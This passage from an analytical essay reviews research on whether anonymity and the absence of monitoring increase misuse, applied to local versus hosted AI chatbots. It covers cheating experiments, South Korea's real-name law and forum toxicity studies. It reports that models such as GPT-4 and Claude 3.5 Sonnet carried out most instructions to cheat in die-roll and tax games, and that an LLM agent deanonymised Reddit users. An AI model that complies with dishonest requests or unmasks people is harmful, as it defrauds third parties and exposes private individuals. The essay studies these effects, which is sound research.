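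Both men had helped develop the SIDE model, which predicts this finding, so they weren't neutral. Still, the finding fits the results with the nurses and the robes, which the older theory doesn't easily explain.

The breakdown of their results, which Vilanova and colleagues describe, is more useful here than the overall result. Group size and anonymity among group members had only small and inconsistent effects on rule-breaking. Anonymity towards people outside the group, the kind a local model gives, had a consistent effect, and people who were less concerned about how others saw them also broke more rules. This is the best support in the older experiments for a T above 1, although most of those experiments involved groups and the acts were seldom serious.

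Huang and Li's meta-analysis of online conformity suggests that some kinds of anonymity matter very little. Across 23 results covering 2,042 participants, the average correlation between anonymity and conformity was 0.16, which means that anonymity accounted for less than 3% of the variation in conformity. The individual correlations ranged from −0.41 to 0.76, so in some studies anonymous people conformed less.

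The average effect of physical separation was 0.05, with an interval from −0.19 to 0.29, which is too wide to support a conclusion. For withholding personal information, the average was 0.04, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.12, so any average effect is likely to be small. But the information in these studies was the sort people exchange when they meet, such as their hobbies and favourite films. A user is more likely to worry about a provider storing their email address and payment card with a record of their prompts.

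### Insults and confidences

Later researchers moved from shocks to online chat, where the usual measure of harm is "flaming", meaning swearing, insults and threats. Lapidot-Lefler and Barak (2012), in *Effects of anonymity, invisibility, and lack of eye-contact on toxic online disinhibition*, randomly paired 142 students from two Israeli institutions and asked each pair to agree on a solution to a dilemma. They varied whether the partners were anonymous, whether they could see each other and whether they had eye contact. Visibility and eye contact can differ because a webcam may show a face without allowing eye contact. The 2 × 2 × 2 design gave eight conditions, with about 18 people in each. The researchers measured flaming through the participants' own reports, experts' ratings and an analysis of the text.

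Lack of eye contact contributed most, although the researchers had expected anonymity to have the strongest effect. Anonymity had no significant effect when averaged over the other conditions, but its effect depended on whether the partners could look each other in the eye.

Groups of 18 are too small to rule out a moderate effect of anonymity. The eye contact result can't help explain a difference between hosted and local users, because neither group makes eye contact with a chatbot.

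Lapidot-Lefler and Barak also describe earlier studies that disagree. Castellá and colleagues found flaming rare in every medium they tested, but more common in text than face to face or on video. Aiken and Waller compared two anonymous groups of students and attributed the flaming to the individuals involved, since everyone was anonymous and how controversial the topic was made no difference.

Anonymity also makes people somewhat more willing to confide. A meta-analysis of 14 studies found an average correlation of 0.184 between anonymity and how much people revealed about themselves online, about as small as the effect on conformity. The results varied a lot between studies, and the type of anonymity, the way researchers measured disclosure and the kind of task did not explain the variation. In one study that Lapidot-Lefler and Barak cite, Mühlenfeld asked students online about shoplifting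 and masturbation and found that they disclosed no more in a written questionnaire than on a video call.

This benign effect makes attempts at misuse harder to count. People who feel freer to confide in a local model may tell it about violent fantasies, crimes they regret or thoughts of suicide, and software could mistake these disclosures for misuse.

### Recent research on online aggression

In the largest recent review, *Online Media Characteristics of Cyberbullying*, Ma and Zhang combined 97 studies published between 2004 and 2025, with 248,316 participants. They compared six features of people's online lives, including time spent online and exposure to violent content. Feeling anonymous was the feature most strongly associated with bullying others.

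This is a correlation, however, and it could arise in at least three ways. Feeling anonymous may lead people to bully. People who want to bully may hide their identity first (a selection effect). In one survey of 695 undergraduates that Kim (2023) cites in *The Faceless*, 64% of the bullies said they had pretended to be someone else. Or bullying others online may make people feel increasingly anonymous, as in a model by Barlett and Gentile that Kim also describes. Having many participants doesn't help distinguish between these explanations.

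*When Anonymity Fades* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 171 American adults watched either a short video explaining that people are not really anonymous online or a control video. Only those who saw the first video came to feel less anonymous. Participants' disinhibition after the videos helped explain the link between which video they had seen and how much they reported bullying others a month later.

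The video changed only what people believed, since their accounts were as traceable as before. This supports the idea that users respond to who they think can identify them. But the evidence for an effect on bullying is indirect, because the researchers randomised which video people saw, not how anonymous they felt, and people who felt more anonymous afterwards could have differed in other ways. The trial also made people feel less anonymous, whereas moving to a local model should make them feel more anonymous. Someone who has just realised that others can trace them may react more strongly than someone who gradually gets used to privacy.

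Kim's results suggest that anonymity affects people differently. In a chat experiment that varied whether the participant and the other player were anonymous, extraverts used more antisocial words when both were identified than when both were anonymous. On Twitter, people who scored high on intellect and imagination used more antisocial words if their accounts were anonymous, but not if they were identifiable. Kim tested several personality traits, so a few patterns like these could appear by chance. But Douglas and McGarty also found more hostility among identifiable writers, so having no audience could lower T slightly.

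### From sweets to serious misuse

These experiments make it plausible that petty misconduct rises modestly when people don't expect to answer for it. The Halloween ratio, though imprecise, suggests an increase, and students gave stronger shocks when nobody was keeping a record. This is reasonable, though weak, evidence that people with a private model would write more fake reviews or get more illicit help with coursework. The argument is much harder to extend to poisoning or terrorism.

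The Halloween ratio may not hold for grave crimes, partly because k, the conscience term in the deterrence calculation, is very low for taking a second sweet but high for nearly everybody when the crime is grave.

T could still be large for grave crimes. Suppose 1 person in 10,000 attempts something terrible on a hosted service, and another 4 would do so if they felt sure nobody would know. T would be 5, larger than the Halloween ratio, even though privacy would have changed the behaviour of only 4 people in 10,000. We can't learn from an experiment with sweets whether those 4 people exist.

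An ordinary experiment with students would also be too small to detect a difference in serious misuse. If 1 student in 1,000 would attempt something serious on a monitored service and 3 in 1,000 would on a private one, researchers would need about 7,800 students in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is about 110 times as many people in total as Lapidot-Lefler and Barak had. A small study that found no serious misuse in either condition would provide almost no evidence about T.

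It is also hard to make people feel unobserved in a laboratory. Students know they are in a study, and even if nobody records their names, they may assume a researcher will look at what they did. The anonymous condition should therefore be less private than using a local model, and experiments could understate the effect as a result. The children in Seattle didn't know they were in an experiment, which is one reason their behaviour is valuable evidence despite the small numbers.

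Other differences could lead experiments to overstate the effect of anonymity. An insult or a shock has an immediate target and can be delivered in a moment of anger, while many serious crimes take planning, money or skill and leave time to reconsider. The children only had to reach into a bowl, whereas a user has to install a local model before typing anything into it.

Finally, experiments with random assignment estimate the effect on the average participant, but calculating the rise in attempts requires T for the people who actually move to local models. An average from students might be too high if most of the people who move are harmless hobbyists or committed offenders, and too low if most had been holding back because they were monitored.

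## Experiments on dealing with machines and being watched

In most of the older experiments, people insulted, gave electric shocks to or stole from another person. Someone using a chatbot is dealing with a machine, and researchers have since tested whether this alone makes people less honest. They mostly study cheating for small sums of money, because they can estimate how much a group cheats without asking anyone to confess.

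### Reporting coin tosses to a person or a machine

*Honesty in the Digital Age* (Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche, 2018) reports two experiments with a total of 848 students in Zurich. In the first, 468 students flipped a coin ten times, usually at home, and reported the results. They earned 2 Swiss francs for each success they reported, up to 20 francs (about $20).

The researchers randomly assigned students to report their results in one of four ways. Some told an experimenter on a Skype call without video, and some typed their results to an experimenter in a Skype chat. Others filled in an online form or called an automated line that played recordings of the experimenters' voices. In all four groups, students answered "heads" or "tails" and knew in advance that there would be no follow-up questions.

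Nobody else saw the tosses, so the researchers couldn't tell whether a particular student had lied. But honest students would average 50% successes, which makes it possible to estimate the cheating in a whole group. Suppose students report all their real successes and turn a share *c* of their failures into successes. The share of successes they report is then

p = 0.5 + 0.5 × c, so c = 2p − 1.

If a group reports 62% successes, for example, its cheating rate is 2 × 0.62 − 1 = 0.24, or 24%.

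| How students reported | Successes reported | Estimated cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| Call to a person | 53.5% in 2013, 54.0% in 2014 | 7.6% |
| Text chat with a person | 55.9% | 11.8% |
| Call to a recorded voice | 60.1% | 20.2% |
| Online form | 62.0% in 2013, 61.3% in 2014 | 23.4% |

Students cheated about three times as much on the form as on a call to a person. The recorded human voice did not restore honesty. When a person was at the other end, it mattered little whether students spoke or typed, since the chat and call results did not differ significantly.

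The conditions differed in whether a person was there when the student made the claim. Punishment can't explain the gap, because nobody could be caught in any condition, and neither can anonymity, because the experimenters always knew each student's name and email address. A few students may have wrongly feared detection. If that fear explained the gap, the more cautious students should have cheated significantly less, but they didn't.

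Maréchal and colleagues think the students cared about looking honest. An honest student has a 5.5% chance of getting eight or more successes. Of the students who reported to a machine, 20.9% claimed that many, compared with 8.4% of those who reported to a person. Claims of six or seven successes, which are easier to believe, were about equally common in both groups.

However, hosted chatbots are machines too, so this effect should explain little of the difference between hosted and local use. It could explain some of the difference if users of hosted chatbots imagine an employee reading their prompts. The effect may also depend on the setting, since two earlier studies cited by Maréchal and colleagues found no significant difference in honesty between telephone and computer.

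### Who prefers the machine

The second experiment studied selection. A new group of 380 students reported ten tosses on the online form. They then tossed the coin ten more times and chose whether to report those results on the form or in a call to the experimenter.

About half the students chose each option. Students were 3.8 percentage points more likely to choose the form for each extra success they had reported in the first round. A student who had claimed nine successes was therefore about 15 points more likely to choose it than one who had claimed five.

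Honest students sometimes get lucky, so the number of successes is an imprecise measure of dishonesty, and the real link between dishonesty and choosing the form is probably stronger. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that in the first round, students who later chose the form had misreported about 22% of their failed tosses, and students who later chose the call about 12%. Everyone used the form in that round, so the form can't have caused this difference.

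The paper shows both a treatment effect and a selection effect. In the first experiment, the researchers assigned the channels at random, so the gap shows that dealing with a machine made people cheat more on average. In the second, they measured cheating under identical conditions before letting students choose, and those who had cheated more preferred the machine.

The researchers invited a random quarter of the students to report their second set of tosses, and 88 took part. Those who chose the form reported 65.9% successes and those who chose a call reported 59.7%, which correspond to cheating rates of about 32% and 19%. These figures alone aren't enough to work out how much of the gap came from the form and how much from the people who chose it. A survey of local users would mix the same two effects, because they too have already chosen.

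The students who cheated preferred the form even though they were no more likely to be caught on a call. People who want to misuse a model might likewise choose a private one because it feels more comfortable, even if they had little chance of getting caught on a hosted service.

### Asking an AI to cheat

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) studied people who let a machine do a paid task for them. In the first study, 597 participants saw the results of ten die rolls and earned one US cent for each point they reported, so a six paid six cents. Some reported the rolls themselves. The others had to instruct a program to report for them, and the researchers varied how these participants gave their instructions.

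| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Told the program what to report for each number | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second study let 801 people decide whether to use the program. About half of those with the option used it, whichever method of instruction they had, and they cheated about as much as people given no choice. Unlike the coin-toss experiment, this study gives little sign that dishonest people were especially drawn to the machine. One reason may be that the rewards were much smaller, at most 60 cents.

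Far more participants cheated by turning the dial to profit than by personally reporting a false six, even though the dial left a record of their choice and a false report left no proof of the lie. Fear of detection therefore does not explain why honesty fell. Participants may have cheated more with the dial because they never had to tell the program to lie.

In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Tempted to cheat?*, Köbis describes later research led by Neele Engelmann, in which people were less likely to misuse a setting called "maximize cheating" than one called "maximize profit". Some who misused the profit setting may not have thought of it as cheating. Explaining how the system worked did not reduce misuse.

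In the die-roll task, 390 participants wrote instructions for both a human and an AI agent in ordinary language, as people do with chatbots. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, but there was no evidence that people asked for more cheating from the AI than from the human. Scientific American quotes one participant who hinted that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

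The researchers also used a game in which people declared income subject to a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. On average, participants told AI agents to declare 82.9% of their income and human agents to declare 85.0%, a small but statistically significant difference.

The agents differed much more. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* reports that human agents followed 42% of instructions to cheat fully in the die-roll task, while OpenAI's GPT-4 followed 93%. In the tax game, humans followed 26% and GPT-4 followed 61%. In further die-roll tests, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time, and the open-weight Llama 3.3 79%. These models are now old, so the exact rates may not apply to current ones.

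These figures measure how often attempts succeed, not how many are made. If people make the same requests of a machine as of a human assistant, the machine will carry out more of the dishonest ones. Users might make more dishonest requests once they learn this, but the experiments didn't test that.

Köbis and colleagues reduced compliance most by adding an explicit ban on false reports to the end of the user's instructions. Rahwan points out in the interview that a user who wants to cheat has no reason to add such a ban. On a hosted service the provider could add it automatically, but someone running a local model controls everything the model receives.

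The results also fit the idea that refusals make excuses harder to sustain, since users can't keep a request vague if the model's reply prompts them to say whether they want a false figure. That effect would come from the reply itself, so a private model that gave the same reply should have much the same effect as a hosted one.

Vague requests are a problem for monitoring, too. Rahwan notes that a log may record a request to "maximize my profit" without showing whether the user meant the AI to cheat.

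### Auditors who can catch people

*Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (Protte and Mir Djawadi, 2025) added a real risk of punishment for lying, which the coin-toss experiment lacked. Each of 170 students at Paderborn University drew a card numbered from 1 to 6 and privately reported the number. One winner per session could receive €15 times the number they reported. Without telling the students, the researchers had made 95 of the 100 cards twos, so they could identify most lies.

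Higher claims were more likely to lead to a check, and bigger lies were more likely to lead to a penalty. Suppose a student drew a two and claimed a six. If that student won, there was a 60% chance of a check and then a 4 in 6 chance of a penalty, making the overall risk 40%. The payment would be €90 without a penalty and €15 with one, so the lie was worth

0.6 × €90 + 0.4 × €15 = €60

on average. An honest winner with a two received €30. Lying therefore paid on average, despite a substantial risk.

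Either the experimenter or an algorithm carried out the checks, and students either knew the rules or knew only that they could be checked and penalized.

| Auditor and rules | Students | Share who cheated | Share who claimed a six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, known rules | 48 | 48% | 13% |
| Algorithm, known rules | 41 | 49% | 10% |
| Person, hidden rules | 43 | 40% | 21% |
| Algorithm, hidden rules | 38 | 58% | 47% |

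When students knew the rules, it made no significant difference whether a person or an algorithm checked them. When the rules were hidden, those who cheated told bigger lies to the algorithm than to the person, but this difference was barely significant (p = 0.044) and based on only 39 cheaters. The evidence that hiding the algorithm's rules led to bigger lies is stronger. The share of students who cheated at all did not differ significantly between the four groups.

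A hosted chatbot is most like the algorithm with hidden rules. Users may know that automated checks exist, but not exactly what triggers them or what happens afterward. If the result carries over, publishing clearer rules might make some violations less extreme without reducing the number of people who break the rules.

But every student faced a possible check, so the experiment can't show how much they would have cheated without an auditor. Estimating the effect of moving to a local model requires that comparison.

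Protte and Mir Djawadi suggest that mentioning penalties may have increased cheating in all four groups by making students more aware of the opportunity. They also think students may have seen lying to an algorithm more as a gamble than as a moral wrong. If some users see breaking a provider's rules the same way, removing the penalty could also remove the sense of gambling. T would then be lower than expected from the fall in risk alone, although nobody has tested this with chatbots.

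### Robots and pictures of eyes

The coin-toss results leave open whether a sign of being watched is enough, or whether people must believe that something will follow from it. In *Robot Presence and Human Honesty*, Hoffman, Forlizzi and colleagues asked people which half of a square contained more dots. In some rounds, participants earned 10 cents for choosing one side and 1 cent for the other, whether or not they were right, so they could earn more by giving false answers.

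Participants worked alone, with an experimenter in the room, or with a robotic head that looked around like an idle exam supervisor. Neither the experimenter nor the robot could see the participant's screen. People cheated in all three conditions, but less when the experimenter or the robot was present. The robot reduced cheating about as much as the experimenter did, but participants felt less guilty about cheating in front of the robot.

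Other studies suggest that a robot's presence doesn't always prevent cheating. In *Human Dishonesty in the Presence of a Robot*, Petisca and colleagues (2022) describe an experiment in which a robot that silently watched people seemed to prevent cheating, but one that also gave scripted instructions did not. They suspect that speaking revealed the robot's limitations. In another study they describe, people doing a task at home cheated as much with a video of a robot watching them as they did alone.

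Petisca and colleagues then tested a robot that showed it was following the game. Their 123 participants silently guessed which side of a virtual die would show the higher number, and reported their guess after seeing the result. The robot reacted if someone scored at least 52 points in a round, a score only about 5% of honest players would reach. According to Protte and Mir Djawadi, people cheated less with this robot than when alone, and a digital avatar that showed similar awareness also reduced cheating.

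A picture of watching eyes is a much weaker signal. Bateson, Nettle and Roberts placed one above an honesty box in a shared coffee room and, according to Hoffman and colleagues, people paid more. Later studies cited by Maréchal and colleagues did not confirm the effect. Cai and colleagues found that a picture of eyes did not affect dishonesty, and in two meta-analyses, Northover and colleagues found that artificial signs of surveillance did not make people more generous.

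The Zurich students were more honest with a person who could not punish them, so people evidently don't have to expect a penalty to behave more honestly. They may need to believe that someone or something has noticed what they are doing and could judge it. That would explain why a robot that reacts to cheating reduces it more than a picture does, although a silent robot sometimes reduces it too.

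A provider's log is more like the picture. It records the user's prompts, but nothing on the screen draws attention to it. A refusal or warning shows the user that the system has detected a problem. If this comparison is right, a local model would increase misuse mainly by removing these visible reactions and the expectation of penalties they create. Removing the log would matter less, except to people who already worry about being logged.

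*The Role of Digital Communication Needs and Norms for Dataveillance-Related Self-Inhibition* (Daoust-Braun, Festic and Latzer, 2026) describes a "chilling effect" in which people who are more conscious of data collection expect more bad consequences from what they do online, and so hold back. It also suggests that people with a strong need to communicate online would hold back less.

### Confiding in a computer

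People may also be more open with computers. In 2014, Lucas and colleagues had people talk to an on-screen interviewer about their health. Some believed a person controlled it, and others believed it was automated. Those who thought it was automated reported less fear of revealing things about themselves, and observers rated them as more willing to disclose.

Conversation may encourage openness as well. *Privacy-Preserving Behaviour of Chatbot Users* (2024) compared answers given to a chatbot with answers to a questionnaire. Both methods used a computer, but the chatbot answers were generally twice as long and contained more information.

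Doubts about privacy don't seem to stop people from confiding in chatbots. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), 82% of 300 ChatGPT users considered their chats sensitive, yet 47% used ChatGPT for health advice and 27% for mental health support. Logging chats may therefore do little to discourage harmless disclosures. It may deter people who want help with a crime more, because they have more reason to fear a record.

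The participants also reported much less sexual roleplay than studies of actual chatbot data have found. They may have used chatbots differently or been reluctant to admit to sexual roleplay. People are likely to be even more reluctant to admit to criminal requests in surveys.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have randomly varied whether people think an AI chat is monitored and then counted their harmful requests. Such an experiment would estimate T much more directly than anything described so far.

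*Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), the nearest study, tested whether workers would replace their own answers with an AI's recommendations. They did so in 30.5% of cases normally and in 26.2% when others could see how much they relied on the AI, so the private rate was about 1.16 times the visible one. The result shows that being observed can change how people use AI, but we can't use it to estimate T for misuse, because following an AI's advice is harmless and the workers were concerned about how someone assessing them would see it.

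Other researchers have randomised different features of a chat. In *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), 520 people talked to an AI system, and about half believed they were talking to a person. That belief changed how often they asked for answers to subjective personal questions. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) recruited 2,800 people and varied the banner above a chatbot. Some banners warned that the chatbot was too agreeable, but none mentioned monitoring.

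A banner about monitoring would be just as easy to display. With 700 people in each of four groups, as in that trial, researchers would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 15% in the share of users who commit a common type of misconduct. That sample would still be far too small to study rare, serious crimes.

A harder problem is that researchers have to see requests to count them, including those from people who believe they are unobserved. In the coin-toss experiment, researchers knew what honest results would look like, so they could estimate cheating from the group's average. No such benchmark exists for prompts, so researchers would have to either deceive participants by reading a chat they had described as private, or admit that they will read it, in which case it is no longer private.

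## What happened when websites changed their identity rules

People post in public on most websites, so researchers can count abusive posts without misleading anyone about who is reading. When a site or a government changes what users must reveal about themselves, researchers can also compare the same forum before and after the change. These studies cover far more people than laboratory experiments do, and they observe real users who may have jobs and reputations to lose.

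These studies are limited as evidence about the misuse of local models. They test the effect of anonymity on posts that other people read, whereas someone can use a local model without being observed. The misconduct in the studies is also mostly swearing and insults.

### South Korea's real-name law

From July 2007, South Korean law required websites with more than 300,000 daily visitors to verify people's identities before letting them post, which sites did using national registration numbers. Users could still post under a nickname, so the site's operator, and through it the police, could identify them, but other readers could not. Someone with a paid chatbot account is in much the same position. In 2009 the government lowered the threshold to 100,000 daily visitors, which raised the number of sites covered from 37 to 153. Online libel was punishable by up to three years in prison.

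For *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors*, Cho and Kim collected about 2 million posts from a political forum where people used nicknames. For comparison, they used a newspaper's forum that already displayed real names. They searched both forums for 34 swear words and 52 slanderous expressions, including a vulgar nickname for the president. This table shows the share of posts that contained swearing in the 60 days before and after the law took effect, and around the same date a year earlier.

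| Forum and year | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Nickname forum, 2007 (new law) | 5.16% | 3.71% |
| Nickname forum, 2006 (no law) | 5.95% | 6.68% |
| Real-name forum, 2007 (new law) | 4.66% | 4.71% |
| Real-name forum, 2006 (no law) | 6.88% | 5.17% |

When the law took effect, the share of posts with swearing fell by 28% on the nickname forum but hardly changed on the real-name forum. If losing traceability had exactly the opposite effect, it would multiply that share by 5.16 / 3.71, or about 1.4, which is a rough value of T for a very minor kind of misconduct.

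However, swearing on the real-name forum fell by a quarter in 2006, when there was no new law, so changes of this size can happen for other reasons. The figures for the six months before and after the law look stronger, because swearing fell from 5.58% to 3.26% on the nickname forum and hardly changed on the real-name forum. But the number of people posting on the nickname forum more than doubled over that period, so the rate may have fallen because newcomers swore less.

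Slanderous expressions fell less. They appeared in 31% of posts on the nickname forum before the law. The paper reports 22.7% for the 60 days afterwards, but its counts imply about 28%.

Cho and Kim conclude that the law mainly changed how frequent posters behaved. The share of posts with swearing halved, from 2.1% to 1.0%, among people who wrote more than 15 posts a month, but fell only from 19.0% to 16.1% among those who wrote just one. These groups did not contain the same people before and after, though, so the figures can't show that any individual became more polite.

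The paper also follows individuals, but its evidence of change among them is much weaker. Of 199 people who swore on the nickname forum in the month before the law, 31.7% swore again in the month after it. Over the same period in 2006, 30.2% of 378 people did. The law doesn't seem to have stopped people who were already swearing, although this measure would miss someone who cut down from ten offensive posts to one.

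A further analysis of the same people can't establish which group changed. It shows the largest drop among those who posted only once, which seems to contradict the paper's conclusion. But it compares them with an average for all kinds of posters in 2006, and someone who seldom posts has fewer chances to swear again.

The law may also have changed less than its name suggests. Cho and Kim note that most large Korean sites already checked identities at sign-up, and that existing members didn't have to do anything new. So for many users, the law probably just made them more aware that the authorities could trace them. That would fit the trial in which a video about traceability made people feel less anonymous without altering their accounts.

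The Korean regulator found that malicious comments fell by just 0.9%, according to a TechCrunch article quoted in Poynter (2012). It's unclear whether this means 0.9 percentage points. If it does, the result is not very different from the 1.45-point fall in swearing that Cho and Kim found.

South Korea's Constitutional Court unanimously struck the law down in August 2012. According to Lee (2012), in *SKorean court ends law requiring real names online*, the judges said the law discouraged people from voicing dissent by making them fear punishment, and found no proof that it had reduced libel or false rumours. Observers thought that repeated leaks of personal data from sites covered by the law had also influenced the decision.

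Lee also reports that some users, including popular political commentators, had moved to overseas services such as Google and Twitter to stay anonymous. Anyone who counted abuse only on Korean sites would have missed this displacement.

### Known to the company or known to friends

A person can be identifiable to a website, to other readers or to both. *The impacts of identity verification and disclosure of social cues on flaming* (Cho and Kwon, 2015) compared these kinds of identification during South Korea's April 2012 election campaign. The government had already announced that it would repeal the law, and only 5 of the 26 news sites studied still enforced it. On every site, readers could comment through an ordinary account or through a social media account, which often showed their face and linked to their profile.

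Among 13,219 political comments, abuse was more common on the sites that still verified identities (18.1%) than on those that didn't (11.5%). It was less common in comments from social media accounts (10.7%) than in comments from other accounts (17.0%).

Taken at face value, this suggests that people restrain themselves when friends can see what they write, but not when only the company knows who they are. With a hosted chatbot, only the company knows who the user is. Switching to a local model would then remove a weak restraint and barely change a stronger one, the opinion of friends.

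But people chose which kind of account to use, and someone who planned to insult a politician had good reason not to do it through Facebook. Websites also chose whether to keep verifying people. On those that did, 71 people wrote nearly half of the comments, so a few prolific users could have strongly influenced the result. Cho and Kwon tried to correct for such differences by matching commenters on how much they wrote and what kind of account they used, but they had no measure of how much people wanted to be abusive before they chose an account.

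Their results for occasional commenters fit this suspicion. Among people who wrote three comments or fewer, the abuse rate was 13.0% for social media accounts and 13.1% for others.

Evidence from other sites suggests there is less abuse under real names, but this evidence has similar problems. One Man and His Blog's *The Times tames trolls with the power of naming* (2023) quotes figures from The Times, a British newspaper that had ended anonymous commenting. The newspaper's systems flagged an average of 1,348 comments a day as toxic in the month before it announced the change and 815 a day in a later month, a fall of 40%. By then 85% of commenters used real names. The count could have fallen because people wrote more politely, because the rudest people left, or because there were fewer comments overall.

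On Mastodon, a social network made up of many separately run servers, *Real Name, Real Face, Real Talk?* found that toxic language was less common on servers with more moderation and among users who showed their name and face. A cautious person may both show their face and avoid insults, so the second correlation doesn't show that displaying a photograph reduces toxic language.

*Digital Social Norm Enforcement* (2016) found that commenters who showed their real names on a German petition website were more aggressive than those who stayed anonymous. Rost, Stahel and Frey analysed over 500,000 comments on the site, where people could choose whether to show their names. They argue that many of the named commenters thought they were defending a moral norm against a public figure who had broken it, and that signing an attack made it more credible and could win the writer approval.

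These commenters also chose whether to be named, so the study can't show that a name made anyone more aggressive. It does show that being identifiable isn't always a disadvantage. Someone who attacks a disliked politician on a petition site may want credit for it, which they can't get from a private prompt.

### Nicknames that people want to keep

A durable pseudonym is a middle option between a real name and complete anonymity. It is a nickname that one person keeps for a long time and cannot easily replace. Its owner can build a reputation under it, and so has something to lose even if no one knows who they are.

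The Huffington Post, an American news site, moved from throwaway nicknames to durable ones and then to something close to real names. At first people could easily open a new account, even after a ban. From December 2013 they had to verify their account through Facebook, but could still comment under a nickname. In 2014 the site handed its comments over to Facebook, so comments carried people's Facebook names and pictures and could appear in their friends' feeds.

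In *Deliberation and Identity Rules* (2021), Moore, Fredheim and colleagues studied millions of comments from these three periods. Swearing and offensive language fell significantly when the site introduced durable nicknames. Some of the worst offenders left, but people who stayed also used cleaner language than before. This change among those who stayed is some of the better evidence for a treatment effect, because it compares the same people under different rules.

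The researchers also measured how much commenters gave reasons and qualified what they wrote. Comments improved on this measure under durable nicknames, then got somewhat worse when Facebook names replaced them, though they remained better than in the first period. More identification didn't always mean better behaviour. But the switch to Facebook names also changed who was reading, and people may write differently for friends than for strangers who follow the news.

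The people who stayed may have become more polite partly because others had. The researchers compare this to the "broken windows" theory of policing, which holds that a tidy neighbourhood discourages crime. In a private chat with a local model, the user sees nobody else's messages. If imitation caused much of the improvement on forums, those results would overstate how much one isolated user changes when accountability disappears.

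Disqus, which supplies comment systems to other websites, reported that the best comments on its service came from people with pseudonyms. Here too, people had chosen what to reveal. According to Poynter, 61% of commenters used pseudonyms, 35% were anonymous and 4% used an identity verified by Facebook.

Naver, South Korea's largest web portal, tried to make commenters' reputations matter more without revealing who they were. On 19 March 2020 it began letting any reader click on a commenter's partly hidden user ID to see that person's past comments on news stories and how many they had deleted. Naver had announced the change only the day before, so people had little time to delete old comments.

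Naver already required a mobile phone number to open an account and allowed at most three accounts per number. This is accountable anonymity, in which other users can't tell who someone is, but the operator or the authorities can identify that person if they break the rules. The new policy did not change this arrangement, but it added a visible record that connected each insult with everything else the same person had written.

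To estimate the effect, researchers found 3,131 news videos that broadcasters had published on both Naver and YouTube, which had no such policy. The videos had 1.7 million comments in total. The researchers then compared the change on Naver with the change on YouTube:

effect = (Naver after − Naver before) − (YouTube after − YouTube before).

This removes the effect of anything that influenced both sites equally, such as a month of unusually bad news. By this measure, comments on Naver became about 24% more positive. Several kinds of hateful comment also became less common, with the largest fall in hostility between generations and the smallest in hostility towards gay people.

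The method can't account for changes that affected only one of the sites. Naver took other steps against malicious comments around this time, such as hiding comment sections until a reader clicked on them and limiting how many comments one account could vote on in a day. The study period also included a national election and the first months of the pandemic, and people who argue about politics on Naver may have reacted to these events differently from YouTube's users. Negative comments aren't necessarily abusive, so the fall in hateful comments is more relevant to misuse than the overall rise in positive ones.

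A second study suggests that many people responded by writing less. *The impact of comment history disclosure on online comment posting behaviors* (Kim, Han and Jiang, 2022) examined whether the number of comments on Naver changed suddenly when the policy began. Malicious comments fell, but so did comments overall. The effect was strongest among older women.

Identity rules can reduce abuse by making people more polite or by making them stop commenting, but when people stop commenting, harmless comments disappear too. If the same happens with chatbots, visible monitoring would discourage some harmless questions along with the harmful ones, and people who move to a local model would ask more of both. An increase in total requests after the move would therefore be very weak evidence of more misuse.

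Naver's experience also supports the idea from laboratory research that a record matters more when people can see it. Its users were already traceable by phone number, but their behaviour seems to have changed when their histories became public. A hosted chatbot is more like Naver before that change, because strangers cannot click on an account and read its conversations. A chatbot account still has some of the value of a durable pseudonym if its owner would not want to lose the saved history.

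Durable nicknames protect privacy less well than they used to. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) tested this on Reddit, where most people post under nicknames. The study began with 25 academics whose usernames revealed their real names, then removed the names and other direct identifiers from their profiles. An AI agent correctly identified 13 of them, got 5 wrong and declined to guess for the other 7. In a second group of 36 people who had discussed their careers, it identified 9 and got 1 wrong.

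The agent worked from details that people had let slip over many posts. A longer history makes a nickname more valuable to its owner but easier to trace. Private prompts leave no such public trail, so the difference in privacy between forums and local models should grow as people learn that their nicknames are traceable.

### An economists' forum whose anonymity broke

Economics Job Market Rumors (EJMR) is a forum where economists exchange news about academic jobs and also post a good deal of abuse. The site gave most users a four-character name that changed from one discussion to the next, so nobody could build up or lose a reputation there.

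The site generated these names from an identifier for the discussion and the user's IP address, the number that identifies a connection to the internet. Ederer, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Jensen (2024), in *Anonymity and Identity Online*, worked out the formula. They computed which addresses could have produced each name, then looked for addresses that matched far more often than expected by chance. This linked about two-thirds of the site's 7 million posts to 47,630 addresses. Several people can share an address and most people use more than one, so the method shows only roughly how widely the abuse was spread.

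Software classified 11.8% of the posts as toxic. A fifth of the addresses produced 81% of the toxic posts, but posting in general was almost as concentrated, with a fifth of the addresses producing just over 80% of all posts. The researchers traced posts to every leading American university and to a hotel that hosts an invitation-only economics conference. Posting from the hotel peaked each July.

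This makes it hard to blame the abuse on a handful of unusually hostile people. But it doesn't show that anonymity made ordinary economists abusive, because people chose to post on EJMR, and most economists presumably never did.

Toxicity also varied with the kind of discussion. About 8% of posts in the job market forums were toxic, compared with 10% in the economics forums and 12% in the off-topic ones, although all three used the same naming system. EJMR was more toxic than 73% of the 1,000 most popular forums on Reddit, where people can also post under nicknames, and had more hate speech than 95% of them. Since all these forums allow anonymity, it can't explain the differences between them. Local customs and moderation probably explain more, as the SIDE model would predict.

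Ederer and colleagues expected people to hold back more when they posted through a university's network, and they did, but only slightly. At the average university address, 11.8% of posts were misogynistic, toxic or hateful, compared with 12.6% at other addresses, a ratio of 1.07. University users may be different kinds of people, or may have posted about different things during working hours. But if fear of an employer's IT department had strongly restrained them, the gap would probably have been wider.

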